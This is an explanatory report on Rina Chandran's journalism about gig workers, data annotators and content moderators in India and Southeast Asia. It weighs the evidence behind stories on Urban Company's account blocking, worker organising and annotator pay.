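# Rina Chandran's reporting on gig workers, content moderators and data annotators in Asia

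## Who Rina Chandran is and what she has reported on work and technology

Rina Chandran is a journalist who reports on technology and society, mostly in Asia. She has repeatedly covered people who get their work through an app or whose work trains and supports artificial intelligence (AI) systems. She wrote much of this coverage for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters, and for the foundation's news site Context, which no longer publishes new reporting but remains online as an archive. She is now a deputy editor at Rest of World, a publication about technology's impact outside the West.

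Before she covered work and technology, Chandran spent more than a dozen years as a business journalist in India, Singapore and New York for Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, according to Splice Media's *Rina Chandran*, a short biography. She joined the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2016, at first to cover land and property rights, according to Stackforce's *Rina Chandran*, a copy of her CV. From March 2022 to January 2023 she was acting technology editor, and her team covered subjects including gig work, content moderation and data annotation. She was the foundation's Asia tech correspondent until March 2024, when she became Southeast Asia editor at Rest of World.

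Rest of World promoted her to deputy editor from 1 January 2025, putting her in charge of its coverage of China and Latin America and of a labour project called Labor x Tech. She moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in about October 2025. For much of this period she edited other people's reporting as well as doing her own, so a reader can easily mistakenly credit her with stories that colleagues wrote.

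### Gig work, annotation and moderation

Gig work, or platform work, is paid work that a person takes job by job through an app or website, usually without an employment contract. For example, a rider for the Indian food-delivery app Zomato earns a fee for each trip. The company behind the app, called the platform, matches workers with customers and sets the terms. The United Nations Development Programme's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) separates location-based work, such as delivery, ride-hailing and domestic help, from online work that people can do remotely. It puts the global gig workforce at an estimated 435 million in 2023.

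Platforms rely heavily on algorithmic management, in which software, rather than a human manager, assigns jobs, sets pay, and rates and penalises workers. If a worker's customer ratings or response times don't meet a threshold, the platform may block the account, which ends the worker's access to jobs. This is known as deactivation, and Indian workers call it ID blocking.

Data annotation, or data labelling, means marking up text, images, audio or video so that developers can use it to train or test an AI system. For example, an annotator might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph so that a driverless car's software can learn to recognise people. Some annotators work for outsourcing firms contracted by technology companies. Others do microwork, small pieces of a larger job that are each paid separately, on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

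Content moderation means reviewing posts, images and videos against a platform's rules and removing those that break the rules. When a Facebook user reports a violent video, a moderator watches it and decides whether it stays up.

Researchers draw the line between annotation and moderation in different places. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, which studied this labour with India's Aapti Institute, treats data workers and content moderators as two groups within the same cross-border supply chains. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, counts moderating among the tasks of data workers. In practice, the jobs overlap. Workers in Kenya labelled hate speech and images of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so they had to look at much the same material as moderators do.

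In all three kinds of work, software or a contractor stands between the worker and the company that profits. A rider deals with an app, and a person who moderates posts for Meta, Facebook's owner, may have a contract with Accenture or Teleperformance instead. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* argues that the moderation industry is structured this way to distance technology companies from direct responsibility. The outsourcing is easy to document, but this account of the companies' motives is a union federation's interpretation. Worker classification, meaning whether a worker is legally an employee, a contractor or something in between, also varies. An annotator at an outsourcing firm may have fixed hours and a monthly salary, while platforms generally treat riders as independent contractors.

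### The stories

Chandran's first story on the subject dates from her time on the land-rights beat. These are the main ones that she wrote, alone or with colleagues:

- **1 October 2021.** Chandran (2021), in *Asia's gig workers strive to match global gains on labour rights*, reported on riders and drivers who were turning to courts and governments for better terms.
- **December 2022.** Context's *As Singapore plans gig worker benefits, some fear earnings hit*, by Chandran alone, is about a plan for pension and injury cover.
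- **March 2023.** Chandran, Adam Smith and Mariejo Ramos reported for Context on annotators in India, Nigeria and the Philippines.
- **March 2023.** Context's *Gigs, scams, ghost work*, by Sumit Khanna and Chandran, follows young Indians into food delivery, microwork and scam call centres.
- **2023, after protests in July.** Context's *India's women gig workers organise with WhatsApp, secret meetings*, by Chandran alone, centres on Urban Company, an app for beauty and home services.
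- **24 March 2026.** Daniela Dib and Chandran wrote for Rest of World about people in Chile, Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines who are resisting data centres and the technology industry's use of digital labour.
- **15 April 2026.** Chandran wrote for Rest of World about voice actors in Brazil, India, Mexico and South Korea who are losing work to AI dubbing.
- **22 May 2026.** Chandran and Popko (2026), in *AI is minting new billionaires, and workers want their share*, started from a dispute over bonuses at the chipmaker Samsung.

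The Singapore story is undated, but it refers to a government announcement "last month" and to other events that place it in December 2022. The annotation story had appeared by 15 March 2023, when the Indian newspaper The Hindu ran it as *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in India, global South* (2023). Context's copy of the scam-centre story, last updated on 24 March 2023, has no byline. The joint credit to Khanna and Chandran comes from a reprint, *Gigs, Scams, Ghost Work*, in the Indian magazine Janata Weekly.

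Prowly's *Rina Chandran*, an entry in a database of journalists, also lists an undated Rest of World interview with the founder of a ride-hailing app that competes with Uber. The interview gives a platform owner's side, which is rare in her reporting on work and technology. Much of her other recent writing for Rest of World covers subjects unrelated to labour, such as age checks on social media, where data centres are built, and the spread of AI-powered cyberattacks.

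None of Chandran's listed stories is mainly about content moderators. Moderation comes up when she quotes other people on it. In March 2023, for example, the researcher Urvashi Aneja told Context that generative AI would draw more low-wage workers into moderation. Context's fuller account of the job, *'Bosses see us as machines'*, is by Chandran's colleague Joanna Gill.

### Labor x Tech

Labor x Tech is Rest of World's project on how technology is changing work. In 2025 it was a network of ten reporters in Manila, Dubai, Istanbul, Taipei, Porto Alegre, Dhaka, Bogotá, Nairobi, Seoul and Jakarta, according to Rest of World's *Labor x Tech Reporting Network*. The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, funded it. Ford Foundation's *Core support to run a global labor-tech reporting network* lists a $500,000 grant for June 2024 to January 2027, half approved in August 2024 and the rest added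 in March 2025. An earlier $200,000 grant, listed in Ford Foundation's *Core support to run a global labor-tech reporting fellowship program*, paid for a fellowship in 2023 and 2024.

The foundation lists both grants under "Fair economies", so it had a social aim in paying for the coverage. Rest of World says that it alone was responsible for selecting and hiring reporters under the earlier grant. This does not establish how far the foundation's money influenced the choice of labour as a subject.

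Chandran is at least two steps removed from writing these stories. Reporters do the interviews and carry the bylines, and Gayathri Vaidyanathan became the project's editor in October 2024 to direct their work, as Roush (2024) reported on the media news site Talking Biz News. Chandran's role from January 2025 was to oversee the coverage as a whole. For example, Michael Beltran, the network's reporter in Manila, wrote the October 2025 story about Filipinos who remotely control robots in Japanese convenience stores, and its findings were his. An editor in Chandran's position can influence which stories run and how forceful they are, but a reader cannot tell from the finished article what she changed.

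Chandran also shares colleagues' work. In January 2026 she posted a Rest of World story on the social network Bluesky, crediting its reporter, Anita Zhang. The story was about call-centre and AI data workers in the Philippines whose employers told them to keep coming to work during typhoons and earthquakes.

### How she builds a story

Most of her labour stories have the same four parts. A worker, usually identified by name and age, describes the job and often cites a sum of money. A researcher or union organiser explains the cause of the problem. The story then includes the company's reply or notes that it did not respond. Finally, a statistic from a government body, an industry association or the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, shows the scale.

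In Chandran's March 2023 story on data annotation, Dinesh Raj, a 30-year-old engineering graduate in the south Indian city of Salem, told Context that he makes $10 to $30 a day on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Aneja, who directs the research collective Digital Futures Lab, called much of this work precarious. Amazon Mechanical Turk did not respond to questions. NASSCOM, the Indian IT industry's association, forecast that India could have up to a million annotation workers by 2030.

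Other stories lack one or two of these elements. The women quoted in the Urban Company story give no figures for their earnings. In the 2021 story, she quotes union and association officials who make the workers' case, but no rank-and-file riders. The Samsung story, which the Indian site Scroll republished, includes comments from the union's leader but none from Samsung.

This kind of reporting is good for showing that a practice exists and how it works from the worker's side. Dinesh Raj said that clients might approve only two of every ten tasks he did. Naga Raj, another Mechanical Turk worker, told Khanna and Chandran that he normally had two or three tasks approved out of ten or twelve, and earned nothing for the rest. Their matching accounts are strong evidence that workers there lose pay on rejected tasks, but they don't establish the site's overall rejection rate or whether these two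 men are typical.

The evidence for pay and other claims also varies in reliability. Most pay figures are what workers remembered or estimated in conversation, but one comes from the January 2023 payslip of an annotator in Nigeria who asked for anonymity. Sheema Parveen, a beautician in Hyderabad, said she had heard of at least two women who killed themselves after Urban Company blocked their IDs. Chandran attributed the claim to Parveen and offered no confirmation, so it should be treated only as hearsay.

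The reporting also depends on who agrees to talk. Several of the workers in these stories were organisers or had joined protests, and people who organise are more likely than their colleagues to have a grievance. The stories include contented workers too, such as Anu K, a woman with a master's degree who was glad to have an annotation job near her home in Kerala. But a handful of interviews, however fairly selected, can't establish how common each experience is.

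The large numbers do not fill that gap. NASSCOM's million and the forecast by NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, of 24 million gig workers by 2029–30 are projected headcounts that don't measure pay or treatment, and NASSCOM represents an industry that wants the work to grow. In both 2021 and 2022, Chandran cited a UN finding that half of online workers earned less than $2 an hour, but both stories were about delivery riders and drivers. "Online workers" normally means people who do remote tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of what a rider in Singapore earns.

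Her stories also do not always corroborate one another. The two from March 2023 both rely on Aneja, the NASSCOM forecast and Muzammil Hussain, the founder of an annotation firm called Tika Data, so where they agree, it is partly because they share sources.

Cunyan Ma, a student at Brown University, describes the same limit across the whole field. In Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026), she says that "most of what we know about data workers comes from anecdotal reports" by authors and journalists. She therefore built an interactive map that connects technology companies and their contractors to data workers around the world. She values the reports for their detail on conditions and pay. Her map draws on news stories as well as worker databases and data she collected herself, so it also depends partly on reporting like Chandran's.

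### In her own voice

Chandran keeps her opinions out of her news stories, and her Bluesky posts are mostly links with a line of summary, though a few give an opinion. In November 2025 she shared a newspaper column on AI and creativity, commenting that people who did not know how to do something used to leave it undone, but "Now AI will do it for you."

On 23 January 2026, Chandran posted about the contrast between the United States and Asian countries that were going ahead with AI regulation, citing South Korea, which had that week become the first country to adopt a comprehensive law on AI safety. The US federal government, she wrote, "refuses to regulate AI" and was trying to stop the states from doing so. On 18 February, during an AI summit in India, she wrote that the most important divide may be between public and private power, because AI is moving economic and increasingly political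 power away from governments, and she asked who gets to govern the companies. That post links to a Rest of World article on the same theme, so the argument may come from the article as much as from her.

In her most personal remark, on 28 April, Chandran wrote that six months in the Bay Area had shown her how different the outlook there was from Asia's, especially on AI. In her view, people in China and Southeast Asia are "way more optimistic" about the technology and have faith that their governments will use it well. The post pointed to an analysis she had published four days earlier. *AI Optimism Surges in Asia, Unlike in the U.S* (Chandran, 2026) opened with a firebomb thrown at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then described research that found Americans far less excited about AI, and less trusting of regulators, than people across Asia.

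That claim is about the general public, and the workers in her stories often sound different. In 2021 Shaik Salauddin, who leads a federation of Indian app-based drivers, told Chandran that his members had gone to the country's top court after state governments ignored their strikes and petitions.

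## How apps manage gig workers, and how the workers organise

Apps manage the drivers in Salauddin's federation and the beauticians in Chandran's 2023 story on Urban Company in much the same way, though their work is very different. The app offers a job, the worker accepts or declines it, the customer leaves a rating, and the results influence which jobs the worker gets next and whether she keeps her account. Chandran described how this affected workers but didn't give the thresholds, which other Indian outlets collected from workers around the time of a nationwide protest in July 2023.

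### From the offer to the rating

Urban Company's beauticians received job offers on their phones from 7 am to 7 pm, NewsClick reported shortly before the protest. Workers can see the job and how far away it is, but not why they were offered it or why offers become less frequent. Shehnaz, a 35-year-old in Ahmedabad whose name The Wire changed, had a rating of 4.9 but said her work had fallen from as many as 30 jobs a month to five or six. She blamed her refusal to buy a plan, costing 2,000 rupees or more, that promised a minimum number of jobs, though she has no way to check whether that was the reason.

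The "response rate" that workers complained about is the share of offered jobs they accept, so it measures availability more than speed. Workers told The Wire that the company now expected beauticians to accept 70% to 80% of the jobs offered in a month, up from 40%. They could also cancel no more than five jobs. Workers could track these figures, but they said that having a good reason for missing the targets made no difference. Ameena, a 29-year-old with a rating of 4.84, took leave for her father's heart surgery and saw her acceptance rate drop to 40%, which would just have met the old requirement. The company blocked her. Meena, a single mother, had already cancelled four jobs when she crashed her scooter on the way to a client in a storm. She lost her account after this fifth cancellation, despite showing her medical records.

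Customers then rate the work, and Urban Company had raised its minimum rating from 4.5 to 4.7 out of 5, according to Inc42's *Urban Company Rocked By Another Protest By Gig Workers*. Workers elsewhere cited minimums from 4.6 to 4.9, perhaps because the rules differed between services or changed over time. A beautician who got four stars from every customer would fall below all of these minimums. Even a small increase in the minimum makes a bad review much harder to offset. If the app takes a simple average, a worker with a single one-star review needs seven five-star reviews to average at least 4.5, thirteen for 4.7 and nineteen for 4.8.

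A worker can see her average but not how the company weighs it against everything else it tracks. Inc42 also described a video in which Abhiraj Singh Bahl, a co-founder of Urban Company, told salon workers that the criteria would become stricter to improve the quality of service, and would include the acceptance rate and a "product usage score". In Southeast Asia, a driver's customer rating is often the only measure of her performance that she can see, according to Tan and Gong's *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia* (2024).

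As Bahl's video illustrates, executives choose the thresholds that the software applies. Tan and Gong similarly argue that it is hard to separate an algorithm's effects from those of the business decisions behind it. Rikta Krishnaswamy of the All India Gig Workers' Union went further in Context's *Man vs Machine*, saying that the industry exists because of deregulation and weakened workers' rights, and that it is a mistake to credit the technology.

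That story is about *Zwigato*, a Bollywood film in which a factory manager loses his job and becomes a food-delivery rider. Context's archived copy has no byline, so Chandran may not have written it. The film is fiction, but its director, Nandita Das, says in The News Minute's *Nandita Das's Zwigato zooms in on ordinary, urban lives of gig workers* that she and her team spoke to former employees of delivery companies and, in confidence, to senior managers in the apps' analytics departments. The app in the film suspends riders who decline more than three orders and has no procedure for dealing with false accusations against them, according to a review in the Deccan Herald.

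### Blocked accounts and appeals

In Context's *Women at India's Urban Company fight for rights*, a 2024 video made with Rest of World, workers said the company may block a low-rated worker temporarily, then permanently if her scores don't improve. Annie Banerji and Almaas Masood reported the video, not Chandran. Workers said they had paid the equivalent of two months' salary to start, so a permanent block costs them more than lost wages.

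Sheema Parveen had worked for the company in Hyderabad for two years when it blocked her in May 2023. She told Chandran that she could appeal only through the app, where she could not reach anyone at the company. Other workers did speak to staff, but found nobody willing to overrule the block. Ameena went to the office twice. Pooja, a 26-year-old in Pune who had missed work while her grandmother was dying, said staff asked for her own medical records and then for her grandmother's death certificate, which she had not managed to get. Monalisa Haldar, an organiser in Kolkata, told The Wire that the app had prompted her to pay 2,000 rupees to get her account back.

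Workers' other option is to go to court, which is slow. Tan and Gong mention a driver in Malaysia who needed more than two and a half years of litigation to get her account reinstated.

Urban Company did not respond to Chandran's request for comment. In a statement on the July protests, it said it had asked "a few partners who were not meeting standards" to leave, and that it kept an open-door policy. In a fuller answer to Context in 2024, it said workers get jobs according to the hours they mark as available, and can take leave, use three "emergency passes" for missed bookings, and get feedback and retraining if their ratings fall. The passes address cases like Meena's, although three would not cover a long illness.

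### Organising by WhatsApp

Beauticians are harder to organise than delivery riders because they go alone from one private home to the next, while riders meet outside restaurants and at traffic lights. For months in 2021, Urban Company's workers used WhatsApp groups to discuss high commissions, the rating system and the lack of any way to complain. Seema Singh, a 36-year-old beautician, told Chandran that once the women saw they had the same complaints, they started to gather discreetly in a park, a few at a time.

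In October 2021 about 200 women protested outside Urban Company's office in Gurugram, near Delhi, and returned in December. The company gave in to some of their demands. It also filed legal cases against four of the organisers, including Singh, which Chandran reported as a first for India's gig economy. She did not report how the cases ended. The company has since told Context that it does not retaliate against workers who raise concerns peacefully, but may go to court over vandalism or physical contact with its employees.

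The protest on 12 July 2023 was much bigger. Chandran reported that thousands of women took part in about half a dozen cities, backed by the All India Gig Workers' Union, and called it the first nationwide labour action by female gig workers in India. They wanted the company to unblock all accounts at no cost, abolish permanent blocking and stop changing the platform without workers' consent, according to *Solidarity with All India Protest of Urban Company Gig Workers* (2023), a statement by the technology workers' union AIITEU. The gig workers' union said that managers in Gurugram refused to accept its list of demands.

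The protests may not have changed the rules. Singh was glad to see so many women in the street in 2023, but said their protest also showed nothing had changed since 2021. Around 50 workers protested in Delhi that October, The Quint reported, and dozens more in Bengaluru in June 2024. A beautician quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*, a summary of the 2024 dispute, said the company would still block anyone whose rating fell below 4.8.

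Chandran's story also follows Manju Goel, a 45-year-old single mother who worked for several months in 2022 at an Amazon warehouse in Manesar, in northern India. Through WhatsApp and snatched conversations, she persuaded about 60 colleagues to join the Amazon India Workers' Association and take part in worldwide protests on Black Friday. She complained about standing for long stretches, lifting heavy packages, few breaks and limited access to toilets. These complaints don't involve an app handing out jobs, so her case provides evidence about organising but little about algorithmic management. Amazon told Chandran that the claims of dissatisfaction "are not true", that conditions were healthy and that workers were free to join a union without fear of reprisal. Goel said her colleagues were afraid of losing their jobs if they joined.

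Such fear makes it harder to organise by phone. Rakshita Swamy, whose workers' collective helped draft a gig-work law in Rajasthan, told Chandran that platforms can also use workers' phones to watch and remove them. Haldar believes that Urban Company kept her off the app because she had spoken out. A year later, the company denied retaliation but did not address her case.

In Indonesia, drivers use chat groups as much for everyday protection as for protest. *Algorithmic and Gender-Specific Challenges of Gig Work in the Indonesian Ride-Hailing Industry* (Yudiani, Naseem and Dillahunt, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 women who drive in and around Jakarta. All belonged to driver communities, but recruiters looked for them where drivers gather between rides, so the sample may overstate how common membership is. Two shared their live location with their group on night trips. Another, driving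 three men to a remote area, started a group call and kept it open in silence until she had dropped them off, so her friends could listen.

Some groups also try to work around the software. When an account is getting few orders, experienced drivers temporarily boost its activity to "warm it up" (Yuana, 2026, *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia's female gig workers*). Members have also gone together to a platform's office after the platform suspended one of them.

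### Do the rules disadvantage women?

In the Urban Company story, Chandran cited "recent research" by the charity ActionAid, which she said showed that algorithms discriminate against women because of their unpaid care work. Women do more of the cooking, childcare and nursing of relatives, so they have fewer hours for paid work and more often have to cancel at short notice. If an app gives more work to people who are always available and the company blocks those who aren't, women will lose more work than men, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Chandran also quoted a similar criticism from Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute that scores platforms on how they treat workers. Fairwork (2023) found that platforms operate as if the typical worker were a mobile, efficient man with no family responsibilities.

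The argument is sound, but "showed" is too strong for the evidence. The ActionAid report, *Platforms of precarity* (Noble and Rodriguez-Malagon, 2023), describes itself as a rapid mapping of existing research plus a small number of interviews. It covers seven countries, not including India. To support the claim about algorithms and care work, it cites a workers' association in Argentina, which said that women couriers had to cut their hours during the pandemic, and a study of seven countries in which women drivers worked fewer hours than men. But fewer hours would lower women's earnings even if the app shared out jobs evenly. To show that the algorithm adds a penalty, a researcher would have to compare the offers or blocks that men and women get for the same hours and ratings.

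ActionAid UK's *Women's rights in the gig economy*, which Chandran cited, also includes some evidence in the platforms' favour. In a survey of 4,900 gig workers in 15 countries, 11% of women had no job before they joined a platform, compared with 8% of men. The report credits the survey to a 2021 article in Rest of World, Chandran's current employer.

Two studies from 2026 add detail about how a penalty might work. Most of the Jakarta drivers said that platform employees had repeatedly told them at company gatherings that working consistent hours strongly affected how many rides they got. This is second-hand, but it comes from the companies' own staff. One mother switched on her app and did a few trips even when her child was sick, so that the day would count as active. Yuana interviewed a single mother who noticed fewer offers after taking several days off sick and became afraid to stop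 working.

Customers' prejudice can affect the numbers too. The Jakarta drivers said that some passengers cancel when they see a woman's name, and that a cancellation can lead to fewer orders, especially if the passenger picks a reason that blames the driver. Yuana points out that the app records the cancellation but not the bias behind it. To avoid cancellations, some women message passengers first to ask whether they mind having a female driver.

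Neither study compared women with men, and Yudiani and colleagues stress that their account of the algorithms rests on what drivers believe. There is good reason to think these rules hurt women more, but the studies can't show by how much. The platforms could easily measure the difference. For example, Urban Company has more than 45,000 contractors, over a third of them women, and could compare how often it blocks women and men, and for what reasons.

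Platforms can also assign work differently. Grab, Southeast Asia's largest ride-hailing company, lets women drivers ask for priority in matching with women passengers. Several of the Jakarta drivers said it also used to send women extra food orders, which spared them the risk of harassment by passengers. An Nisa, a women-only ride-hailing app in Kenya, assigns each trip to the nearest driver regardless of how many hours she has worked, according to its founder in Context's *Gig workers, from cleaners to cabbies, tackle 'sexist' algorithms*, which other reporters wrote. One of its drivers said its rates were sometimes almost double those of bigger apps, but it had far fewer customers.

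### Urban Company's high score

Chandran acknowledges that Fairwork had ranked Urban Company first among a dozen Indian platforms the year before the big protest. Fairwork (2022) gave it seven points out of ten, while Amazon Flex, Dunzo, Ola, PharmEasy and Uber got zero.

The score covers five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth a basic point and an advanced point, and a platform must earn the basic point to get the advanced one, as NDTV explained. Fairwork's researchers use published material, interviews with workers and, where possible, evidence from the platforms. Urban Company did well partly because of its written policies. It was one of three platforms with a financial safety net for workers who fell ill, according to press coverage that Fairwork lists. In the Fairwork (2024) report, it was one of only two platforms that guaranteed all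 their workers a minimum wage.

These policies are worth having, but they do little for a worker whose account is blocked, because a minimum wage protects people who are still getting jobs. The ranking is also relative, and five companies scored zero, so first place is a modest achievement. No platform earned all five basic points in 2022, and the same report criticised platforms for refusing to recognise or negotiate with any collective body of workers, as Gupta reported in the magazine Entrepreneur.

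Timing also explains some of the gap. Fairwork published the ranking in December 2022, and the workers' complaints the following July were about new, stricter rules. But timing can't explain all of it, because the women who protested in 2021 already objected to the rating system, and Fairwork ranked the company second that year, with five points. The ranking and the protests are compatible, because Urban Company may have been better than most Indian platforms on pay and sick cover but harsh on workers who missed its targets. In 2024 Fairwork gave no Indian platform more than six points.

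### Letting drivers bid

Chandran's interview with Arsen Tomsky, the founder of inDrive, describes a different way to run a platform. Prowly lists the interview among her articles. inDrive started in Yakutsk, Siberia, now operates in nearly 900 cities, and is the most downloaded ride-hailing app after Uber.

Most ride-hailing apps match a driver with a passenger and set the fare. On inDrive, an algorithm only recommends a price, based on the start and end of the trip. Drivers can accept, decline or make a counter-offer, and the passenger chooses among the bids. In Rest of World's *Uber alternative inDrive expands with super-app plans* (2025), Tomsky said that drivers see the full information, face no penalty for skipping a trip and pay a commission of about 12%. If that is accurate, drivers don't face the pressure to accept jobs that Urban Company's workers complained about.

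But bidding also puts pressure on drivers, some of whom have complained that they are often forced to agree to lower fares, Chandran noted. This is to be expected when many drivers want the same passenger, because a driver who holds out for a better price can lose the trip to someone more desperate. The low commission offsets some of the loss. Uber took 25% in Bangladesh, according to Noble and Rodriguez-Malagon, so a driver there would keep 75 taka of a 100-taka fare. At 12%, she would keep the same amount from a fare of about 85 taka, so bidding leaves her worse off only if it lowers fares by more than about 15%. Tomsky gave no figures on fares, and the interview quotes no drivers, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. inDrive is also testing an option in some cities that lets the algorithm set the fare.

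### India and Southeast Asia now

More recent reporting from India suggests that platforms have tightened their control since Chandran's story. Varsha Bansal, a journalist interviewed in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025), has reported that Urban Company assigns some jobs automatically. She recalled the company explaining that workers might otherwise miss a booking and the income from it. But automatic assignment means workers can't decline a job beforehand, and a woman who can't do it presumably has to cancel. In March 2025 the company advertised domestic workers who would arrive within 15 minutes, at an introductory price of 49 rupees (57 US cents) an hour. The Indian outlet Decode later found that Urban Company had used generative AI to make workers' profile photos look more "professional" without their consent.

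Other Indian platforms have added their own controls. In 2024, Bansal reported that the food-delivery app Swiggy had made riders' health insurance depend on performance targets. In an earlier investigation, she found that Uber's facial-recognition check locked drivers out after slight changes in their appearance. She had no access to the software, so she surveyed drivers in five cities and kept 150 usable answers out of 300. Her survey shows that the lockouts happened and how they affected drivers, but a sample gathered this way can't establish the error rate.

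Tan and Gong found that drivers in Southeast Asia often don't know how apps assign jobs, so they stay on call for long stretches and accept trips against their own judgement. Some suspect that the system slows their orders just before they reach a bonus target. Drivers have protested by switching off their apps together, but support is uneven. In a survey of 550 platform workers in Thailand, about half did not favour protests and strikes. In Malaysia, drivers can't form a union unless they count as employees. Uber warns that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

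## How data annotation and content moderation are done and paid

In September 2025 Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets drivers label AI training data for extra money, according to Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026). Most annotation work still comes through microwork sites, where people with an account compete for tasks, or outsourcing firms, which pay a monthly salary. Chandran's two stories from March 2023 cover both. Context reported that India had about 50,000 freelance annotators and 20,000 full-time ones at the time.

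### Who bears the risk

Dinesh Raj, the Mechanical Turk worker in Salem, works at night because American clients post more jobs then. Naga Raj told Khanna and Chandran that accounts are hard to get and that the site has few tasks for workers in India. Dinesh Raj sometimes rents out his account to other Indian workers he knows through a Facebook group. Aapti Institute's *Engineered precarities* (2026), which draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations, reports that some companies try to prevent such rentals by checking workers' identities over live video.

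Newcomers often don't know what they are signing up for. A researcher told the Indian news site BehanBox that advertisements on YouTube and LinkedIn leave out the hours, the payment system and the final customer. One influencer promised 100,000 rupees a month for part-time work on a phone, at least four times what a full-time annotator earned at a small-town firm in 2023.

A microworker bears almost all the risk. She earns nothing while she looks for tasks, she supplies her own computer and internet connection, and the client can reject what she submits. As an independent contractor, she has no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. An outsourcing firm takes on some of this risk, because it trains its staff and pays them a salary even if a batch takes longer than expected. Muzammil Hussain, the founder of Tika Data, told Context that clients don't pay much for simple work, so he cut costs by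 setting up in small towns and villages.

But a firm can pass the risk of losing a client's work back to its staff. Fairwork (2025) studied Appen, an annotation company whose clients include Amazon and Nvidia, at a site near Manila with about 1,400 data workers. Their contracts last as long as a client's project, with no fixed end date. When the client withdraws or sends less work, Appen puts workers on unpaid "mandatory time off". Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, but one annotator said she had sometimes waited months. Nearly half of the workers surveyed had been there for three years or more, and Appen did not offer them permanent contracts.

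Fairwork received 129 survey responses, from about 9% of the workforce, and interviewed 14 workers. It did not aim for a representative sample, and managers helped advertise the survey, so its percentages are rough. The evidence on unpaid time off is stronger, because managers confirmed the practice and defended it as a source of flexibility.

### What annotators earn

Chandran and her colleagues reported the pay figures in this table in early 2023. Dinesh Raj's earnings in the last column are based on an assumed 22 working days a month, to make them comparable with the others.

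| Worker | Type of work | Pay as reported | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinesh Raj, India | Microwork | $10–$30 a day | 220–660 |
| Annotators at small-town firms, India | Outsourcing firm | $200–$300 a month | 200–300 |
| John Anthony Abayari, Philippines, in 2019 | Freelance | 12,000 pesos a month | 218 |
| Abayari in 2023 | Freelance video annotation | 40,000 pesos a month | about 720 |
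| Anonymous rater, Nigeria | Outsourcing firm | 127,500 naira a month | 274 |

Abayari, who was 25, more than tripled his pay in about four years. He freelances for local and foreign firms, so he doesn't fit neatly into either of the two main routes. He called the work tedious and said he would take another job if he got the chance. His pay in 2023 was about two and a half times the 16,222 pesos ($278) a month that Appen's staff earned in Fairwork's later study. Appen paid more than the legal minimum, but only 5% of the workers surveyed said they never worried about covering their living costs. Abayari's case shows that a salaried job doesn't always pay more than freelancing, though one successful freelancer can't show what freelancers typically earn.

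The Nigerian rater's salary works out at about $1.50 an hour. An Indian annotator on $220 a month would earn about $1.25 an hour if she worked eight hours a day for 22 days.

For microworkers, the hourly rate depends heavily on how much of their work clients accept:

effective hourly pay = approval rate × pay per task × 60 ÷ minutes per task

Clients approved two in ten of Dinesh Raj's tasks. He didn't say what each task paid or how long it took, but suppose, for illustration, that a task pays 5 cents and takes 30 seconds. That is 120 tasks an hour, a pace some Indian outsourcing centres demand, according to BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs On Women's Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour*. He would make $6 an hour if clients approved everything, but with two approvals in ten he would make $1.20. If he also spent a third of his time looking for tasks, that would fall to 80 cents.

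At $1.20 an hour, he would earn $9.60 in an eight-hour day, just below the bottom of the range he gave. To earn $30 in the same time, he would need clients to approve about 63% of his tasks. The approval rate of two in ten may therefore apply only to his bad days, or his tasks may pay more than in this example. Either way, his income depends on client decisions he can't predict.

Salaried annotators don't lose pay when a task is rejected, but they can end up working unpaid overtime. The Nigerian rater said his employer, Hugo, paid only for overtime it had explicitly requested. If he worked ten hours for eight hours' pay, his hourly rate would fall from $1.50 to $1.20. Hugo told Context that overtime was voluntary and fully paid.

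At Appen, some projects require eight hours of "tool time", or time spent actively submitting tasks. After two minutes without activity, the software counts the worker as idle. Marites told Fairwork that annotators ask each other to click their mice so they can go to the toilet. Carlos, a 37-year-old colleague, said they had to work extra hours if a power cut made them miss the target. During the study, Appen stopped using a tool called Time Doctor, which could monitor workers' screens, but Fairwork doesn't list tool time among the practices the company changed.

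### Are these good jobs for women?

Anu K's job at Infolks, an annotation firm in the small Kerala town of Mannarkkad, is the most favourable example of annotation work in Chandran's reporting. Anu had a master's degree but had been a stay-at-home mother. Infolks trained her for two months and then paid her about $220 a month for regular daytime hours. "Being in the IT sector was the dream for me," she told Context, and her family was pleased that she had no night shifts. Hussain argued that 15,000 to 25,000 rupees is a very good salary in a village where women have few other options, "so they are happy". As an employer, he benefits from low wages, but Anu's account supports his claim.

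Urvashi Aneja, the researcher who appears in both stories, was far more critical, telling Context that workers like Naga Raj rank lowest in the AI industry and can't expect the work to bring them better pay or new skills. The research group IT for Change found in 2021 that women in India often paid large sums on the grey market for a Mechanical Turk account, then got the dullest and worst-paid tasks. Fewer than a quarter of the site's Indian workers were women.

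IT for Change studied microwork, while Anu works for a firm, so these findings are consistent with her experience. A firm that hires locally and provides computers removes some of the barriers that keep women off microwork sites. Aneja's objection about prospects applies to both kinds of work, and Anu's case can't settle it because she is only one worker and has just started her job.

In early 2026, BehanBox spoke to women who had done the work for longer. Gowri, a 28-year-old who had hoped to move into software engineering, left a company near Chennai after 18 months because she saw "no future in this role". She then applied for 20 jobs in eight months and got none. Beena, in Hyderabad, asked her employer for a certificate covering only one of her two years there, because she feared two years without promotion would look like stagnation.

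A local job can also limit a woman's choices. Ashima, in her early 20s, planned to study for a master's degree in Chennai until a data company opened an office in her home town, Chittoor. Her family asked why she needed to leave, and she came to regret staying.

Working from home was an improvement for Muskan, a mother in Mumbai who records scripts for a women's health chatbot. In her previous job as a teacher, she got up at four to cook for the family before a long commute. But she now pays for her own mobile data, has paid a doctor to treat her eye strain and back pain, and doesn't know whether the work will last another six months.

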